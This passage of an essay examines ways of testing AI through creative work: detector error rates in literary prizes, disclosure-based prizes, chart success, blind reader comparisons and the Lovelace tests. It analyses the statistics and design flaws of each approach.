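The low error rate may not hold for every kind of fiction. Orélien argued that his accusers had misunderstood the repetition and rhythm of Haitian and Caribbean literature. Népszava's *AI-gyanú miatt lekerült a Goncourt-listáról az ősz egyik legnagyobb francia könyvsikere* (2026) reports that other detectors rated the same passages of his novel as probably human. A jury could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing among detectors, though the disagreement doesn't show that Pangram was wrong, because the other detectors may be worse.

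A detector's false positive rate on the particular kind of writing matters a great deal. Suppose a prize receives 1,000 stories, AI wrote 50 of them, and the detector catches 49 of those. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it wrongly flags about five of the 950 stories written by people, and 91% of its flags are correct. If the rate is 10% because the prize attracts an unusual style, it wrongly flags 95 of them, and only 34% of its flags are correct.

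A prize can estimate how often a detector wrongly flags stories like its own by running the detector on winners from before 2020, when no AI could have written them. A Pangram scientist said the company's detector had flagged none of the Commonwealth Prize's earlier winners, which is some evidence that it doesn't mistake the prize's usual style for AI writing. But a few dozen stories can't rule out a substantial error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 6% of human stories, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 50.

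Short insertions are harder to find. Philippe Jaenada, who won the 2026 Goncourt for another novel, had announced that his book contained half a sentence written by AI and invited readers to find it. Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) reports that he received dozens of guesses, all wrong, before he revealed the ten words. That is too little text to credit AI with his prize.

The Goncourt Academy now plans to specify that only a book written by a human can win, according to Boursorama's *Quatre écrivains en piste pour le prix Goncourt* (2026). That is a sensible rule for a literary prize, but it makes the prize useless as a test of AI, because an AI-written book could win only if whoever entered it hid the evidence of authorship that a tester would need.

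### A prize that asks for the prompts

The Prix Pascal, which three French entrepreneurs launched in October 2026, instead accepts unpublished French texts written with AI and about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. IDBOOX's *Littérature et intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that each entrant submits a two-page synopsis, an anonymous manuscript and a "digital creation notebook" describing the models, prompts and exchanges behind the text. Entries closed on 30 November, and the organizers plan to announce the winner in early December.

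Auditors can answer much of the audit's first question from the notebook, and could answer the second if entrants include the versions they rejected. Entrants also lose nothing by disclosing their model, because under the rules the choice of model is information for the jury and not a ground for exclusion, according to Antena 3's *În Franţa, se premiază, mai nou și lucrările literare*.

The main weakness is verification. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«جائزة باسكال» الأدبية للأعمال المكتوبة بمساعدة الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the organizers haven't said who can determine the machine's share. An entrant who wants to seem a serious writer could leave out a prompt that produced a whole chapter. The organizers could ask for complete logs from the AI company instead of a notebook written afterwards, then rerun some of the prompts to see whether they produce similar text.

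A Prix Pascal winner will also have beaten only other books written with AI. Its victory won't show how it compares with an ordinary novel, or whether the AI could have written the book without the person who kept the notebook. The organizers could test the second point by adding a category in which every entrant gives the AI the same one-paragraph prompt and may not edit the result.

### How much a hit would prove

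Popularity depends heavily on luck, even among songs that people made. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands. They divided some of the listeners into eight separate groups, and each person could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere.

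Fame, like luck, helps a work become a hit. *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that "GG EZ", another Korean song with an AI voice, spread partly through videos in which pop stars, including Jung Kook of BTS, joined a dance challenge. Prizes sell books in much the same way. In the week Jaenada won the Goncourt, his novel rose from 42nd to third on the French bestseller list and sold 29,075 copies, according to Martin's *La politique bouscule les meilleures ventes* (2026). If an AI won a big prize and then had a bestseller, the two successes would therefore count as little more than one passed test.

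This test has had more attempts than any other output test. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer has detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks since early 2025. If each had a one in a million chance of becoming a hit, about 42 would become hits.

A hit song from a music generator would be poor evidence of generality, even if it owed nothing to luck or fame. Suno and Treblo were trained to make songs and could not do unrelated work such as running a tea shop. A general AI might well make less successful songs than these specialized systems, so its failure to produce a hit would be very weak evidence against its generality, as with the bestseller test.

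A novel is somewhat better evidence of general ability. Its author has to keep track of characters over hundreds of pages and know how people behave in situations as different as funerals and job interviews. The models that can do this also write software and answer legal questions, but researchers can test those other abilities directly, without waiting to see whether a book sells.

A fairer popularity test could give one unchanged system a single instruction to write and release 20 songs, with no person choosing among them. Twenty unsigned songwriters would release one song each. Every song would appear under an invented name and get $1,000 for advertising, which the AI or the songwriter would spend as they liked. After six months, the tester would compare each group's median number of genuine plays, so that one lucky hit couldn't decide the result. The same system would then have to repeat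 the test with short stories, which would rule out a program that only makes music.

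## Blind comparisons of machine and human works

In a blind comparison, the tester gives people a machine's work and a person's work without naming the makers, then asks for a judgment. This removes outside advantages, such as a famous rapper's name that can take a song to first place or a prize that can sell a novel. It is also much quicker than waiting for chart results, since a reader can compare two short passages in a few minutes.

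Testers ask judges two questions, which work a machine made and which work is better, and news reports often confuse them. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who would let an artistic program pass a version of the Turing test if its work were either indistinguishable from a person's or valued as highly. Judges could easily identify an AI that painted everything in the same shade of purple, but they might still find its paintings more beautiful every time. Conversely, a bad AI poem may be impossible to tell from a bad human one.

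### Guessing who made it

The best-known study of this kind is dated because it used ChatGPT 3.5. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used the first five poems the model produced in the style of each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems and five imitations of a single poet. They correctly judged whether a poem was written by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In another, 696 people rated ten of the poems, and the AI poems scored about one point higher on average for overall quality on a seven-point scale.

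In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), Ernest Davis replied that the poems are easy to tell apart, since nearly all of ChatGPT's rhyme in one of two simple patterns. He proposes a rule that attributes to ChatGPT any single couplet, any Shakespearean sonnet and any poem in four-line verses with those patterns. The rule is right about 88% of the time, although it wrongly attributes all five Shakespeare sonnets in the comparison to ChatGPT.

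The texts therefore differed, but readers misinterpreted the differences. Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the simpler poems, expected AI to write worse ones, and concluded that a person must have written the ones they liked. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis thinks they would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. The 46.6% score mostly reflects what people in 2024 believed about AI poetry.

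In October 2025, Ipsos played three music tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries on behalf of Deezer, and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Two of them were. Wendel reports that 97% of the listeners failed, which presumably means they got at least one track wrong, though Deezer doesn't define failing. If so, they did worse than chance, since someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight and fail 87.5% of the time. Perhaps many listeners assumed that no more than one of the three could be AI, which guaranteed a mistake.

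The choice of tracks probably mattered too. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Three tracks are too few to show how often people would misidentify music in general. Deezer doesn't report which track people liked best.

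### Fifty authors and their imitators

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs. They paid the writers $75 per excerpt of up to 450 words to imitate 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers got 20 sample passages by the author they were imitating, a description of that author's style, and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain.

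The AI models worked under two conditions:

- **Prompted.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers and nothing else. This produced 150 pairs of excerpts, each with one by a person and one by an AI.
- **Fine-tuned.** The researchers gave 30 copies of GPT-4o further training, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's words. They held back the passages that the writers had to recreate. This produced 90 pairs.

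The 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers. To judge quality, they chose the better-written of two excerpts. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI's text 75% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 3 and the odds of choosing the human text are 1/3. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 1/3, which is 9. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI, then:

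odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 is a tie, and a ratio below 1 favors the human writers. Squaring makes a preference look stronger than it is. At a ratio of 9, readers chose the AI three times as often as the human writers.

| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
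| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The shares for the fine-tuned models come from the study, and those for the prompted models follow from the formula.

Experts rejected the prompted models' prose about three times in four, but after fine-tuning they preferred the models' prose to their own colleagues' on quality 58% of the time. The margin of error runs from about 52% to 63%, so the preference is real but may be small. The experts' verdict changed partly because fine-tuning removed many of the clichés they dislike. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

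If specialized training at a median cost of $81 per author can turn a clear failure into a pass, passing such a test is weak evidence of general AI. Training GPT-4o on the complete works of Han Kang made it more specialized, if anything, and the researchers needed a separate copy of the model for each author, much like a separate program for each job on Nilsson's list.

People also did much of the work. English literature students helped to choose the authors and wrote the descriptions of their styles. The content of each passage came from something the imitated author had already written, so neither the AI nor the writers competing with it had to decide what should happen. Those writers were talented and young, and the AI was compared with their imitations of authors such as Han Kang rather than with the authors' own work.

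### Why the studies disagree

AI has lost other blind comparisons by wide margins. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to find out why in *The Reader is the Metric*, which reanalyzes five collections of judgments covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The table shows four of these collections.

| Human writers | AI | Judges | How often judges preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers | BART-large, a small model | Business students | 58% |
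| Writing students | 12 language models | Literature students | 23% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Critics | 13% |
| Authors of *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Critics and writers | 2% |

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, then looked at which features the program relied on. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, cared most about elaborate sentences and a rich vocabulary, as long as the text was easy to read. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm and how emotion changed through the story.

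The reasons judges gave in the imitation study fit this pattern. Lay judges often praised an excerpt for being easier to follow, while experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*). But reading a lot may not be enough to give someone an expert's taste. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) found no significant link between readers' preferences and their reading habits.

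In the table, the critics judged accomplished authors and the business students judged average ones, so we can't separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the human writers. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, both groups of judges read the same excerpts. Experts chose the prompted AI for quality 27% of the time and general readers 57%, so the choice of judges alone made a difference of 30 percentage points, and a developer could truthfully report either number.

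Experts also agree with one another more than general readers do. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.41 on the quality of the prompted excerpts and the general readers scored 0.08. However, experts who attended similar writing programs may simply share a taste. I would use general readers to predict sales and experts to judge literary quality, but neither group is qualified to judge whether an AI is general.

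The most successful AI in the table, BART-large, was also the least general. It was a small model fine-tuned to write film synopses and would have been useless for most other work. GPT-4 could do far more but was preferred much less often, because it faced a much better writer and harsher judges. Comparing an AI with average writers is therefore likely to produce false positives.

### Judging the text or guessing the maker

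Readers in a blind comparison can still guess which work is the machine's. In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by AI and by people, and 54% preferred the AI's, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, by Read, argues that many people in such quizzes want to prefer human writing, so they guess which passage a person wrote and choose it. If they guess wrong, they vote for the AI, and the quiz has measured their ideas about AI style instead of the quality of the prose.

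Experiments with labels suggest he is partly right. In a study described in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), researchers told 1,682 people, sometimes falsely, whether a person or an AI had written each of six stories. The AI's stories scored 6% higher for quality, and believing that a person had written them added another 3%. Because readers had been told who wrote each story, guesses about the author can't explain the whole 6% unless many readers disbelieved the label. In the poetry study, ratings differed by 0.8 points depending on the label and by 1.0 depending on the actual author.

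Researchers disagree on how strong the bias is. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes a dislike of AI writing that persisted when researchers tried to reduce it, while *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction. The tester can at least ask readers, after they have chosen, which work they think the AI made, then check whether the AI still wins among those who guessed correctly.

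### Short excerpts and whole novels

A novel of 90,000 words is as long as 200 of the excerpts in the imitation study. If an AI had a 1% chance of making a serious blunder in each 450 words, such as bringing back a dead character, a reader of one excerpt would rarely come across one, but a reader of the whole novel would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that an excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain in a longer work. But they say the models they used couldn't keep a plot coherent over thousands of words on their own.

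The best evidence on longer reading comes from translations. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare two English versions of about the first 8,000 words of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. A professional had translated one version, and AI agents had translated and revised the other. Two readers compared the versions for each of the 15 novels. They preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be due to chance, and correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30.

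The same readers then compared the two versions side by side, about 300 words at a time, and chose the human translation in 522 of 772 cases (68%). This preference was significant, even though the readers could hardly tell which version was the AI's. The AI's quality also varied more within a book than the professional's did. The study didn't test whether an AI could sustain a novel of its own, since the original authors had supplied the plots and characters.

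Nobody seems to have run a proper blind comparison of whole original novels. *AutoFiction* collects reviews and comments on 41 AI-written books, but these can't show whether readers would choose an AI novel over a human one. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) calls it impractical to have people judge such long works on a large scale, but a single test is affordable. Reading two novels takes about 12 hours, or $330 at the $27.50 an hour that Ferstler and colleagues paid, so 20 pairs of novels with 20 readers per pair would cost $132,000.

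### The pick of the batch

A tester can also decide the result by choosing which works to enter. Suppose an AI and a human writer are equally good. If each submits one story, the AI should win half the time. But if the AI writes ten stories and somebody with the judges' taste submits the best one, the AI should win 10 times out of 11 (91%), because each of the 11 stories is equally likely to be the best.

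This selection has affected real studies. Gajewska describes an experiment with poems by GPT-2, an early language model, in which readers couldn't reliably spot the machine's work when a person had picked its best poems, but could when the researchers chose poems at random. Gajewska's own study asked 46 students about pictures from the image generator DALL-E 2, and in some conditions they did no better than chance. The pictures came from OpenAI's social media posts, which are unlikely to include the company's failures.

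The New York Times quiz had the opposite problem, because the AI chose the human works it was compared with and could make its own writing look better by choosing weak ones. mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, notes that Claude picked the human passages before writing its own versions, and that not all of those passages are especially good. The tester should have someone other than the AI choose the human works and should accept the AI's first attempt, as Porter and Machery did.

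### The Lovelace test

All these comparisons can reward skillful imitation. Another kind of test asks whether the machine originated anything. It takes its name from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that the Turing test encourages programmers to build tricks. They proposed that a machine should pass only if it meets three conditions:

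1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. It can repeat the process that produced the output, so the output wasn't a hardware fault.
3. Its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output.

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test. Anyone able to build the machine could, with enough time, work out how it produced the story, if necessary by tracing it back to the training data. Today the stronger objection seems to be that machines could pass too easily. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues that generative models come closer to passing because they learn without an expert's instructions, and nobody can say in detail why a large language model chose one adjective over another.

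The dispute is about what counts as an explanation. If "it learned from millions of books to predict the next word" is enough, every language model fails. If the designers must account for each choice, every large neural network passes, including KataGo, which can only play Go. Neither reading helps a tester recognize general AI. A model that passes now would also fail if researchers found a way to explain its choices, even though its stories would be as good as before.

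### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl's replacement test doesn't require that the AI's designers be unable to explain how it produced the work. A human evaluator names a type of work and a set of constraints, and the AI has to produce a work that satisfies them. A referee can veto any request that would be unrealistic for an average person. In Riedl's example, the AI has to write a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl rescues the planet with the help of a talking cat. The constraints make it hard to pass by copying, since such a story has probably never been published.

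Each evaluator begins with one constraint and adds another every round until the AI fails. The score is the average, over all the evaluators, of the round in which the AI first failed:

score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_H) / H

Here H is the number of evaluators and n₁ is the round in which the AI failed the first evaluator. If it fails three evaluators in rounds 4, 7 and 10, it scores 7. Riedl describes this score as the average number of challenges passed, but that average is 6, because the AI passed 3, 6 and 9 challenges before failing.

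In 2014 no story generator could pass the test. A current chatbot can write the story about the cat in seconds, so evaluators now need much harder constraints. Riedl acknowledges that the test has no score at which a machine counts as intelligent, which makes it better for ranking systems than for declaring that general AI has arrived. The test also ignores beauty, since a story need be no better than an unskilled person could manage, and a dull one passes if it meets the constraints. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the test takes a great deal of human effort.

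### Whether originality needs generality

Riedl argues that making up stories requires common sense, planning and an understanding of other people's minds, so a test of storytelling is also a test of intelligence. This is plausible for stories, but a program can be original without such broad abilities. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, which could only play Go, made a move that astonished professional commentators and helped it win. The move was new, surprising and valuable, which are Boden's three criteria for creativity.

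A lack of originality is weak evidence in the other direction, because most adults have never written an original story.

Comparing works in pairs is also a poor way to detect originality, because a reader who sees one AI story can't tell whether its plot recurs in the AI's other stories. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews research in which language models reused plot elements across stories, while human plots rarely recurred. A tester could ask one AI for 30 stories and 30 people for one each, then have readers judge each set as a whole. The readers would then notice if, for example, eleven of the AI's stories ended the same way.

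To test generality, an evaluator could use Riedl's constraints to require other kinds of knowledge. The evaluator might ask for a detective story in which a mistake in a tax return exposes the murderer, with all the figures a reader needs to find it. An accountant would check the return, and ordinary readers would judge the story. An AI fine-tuned on one novelist's complete works would probably write a fine opening paragraph but make errors in the tax return. The next request might be for a comic song that correctly teaches the rules of an unfamiliar card game.
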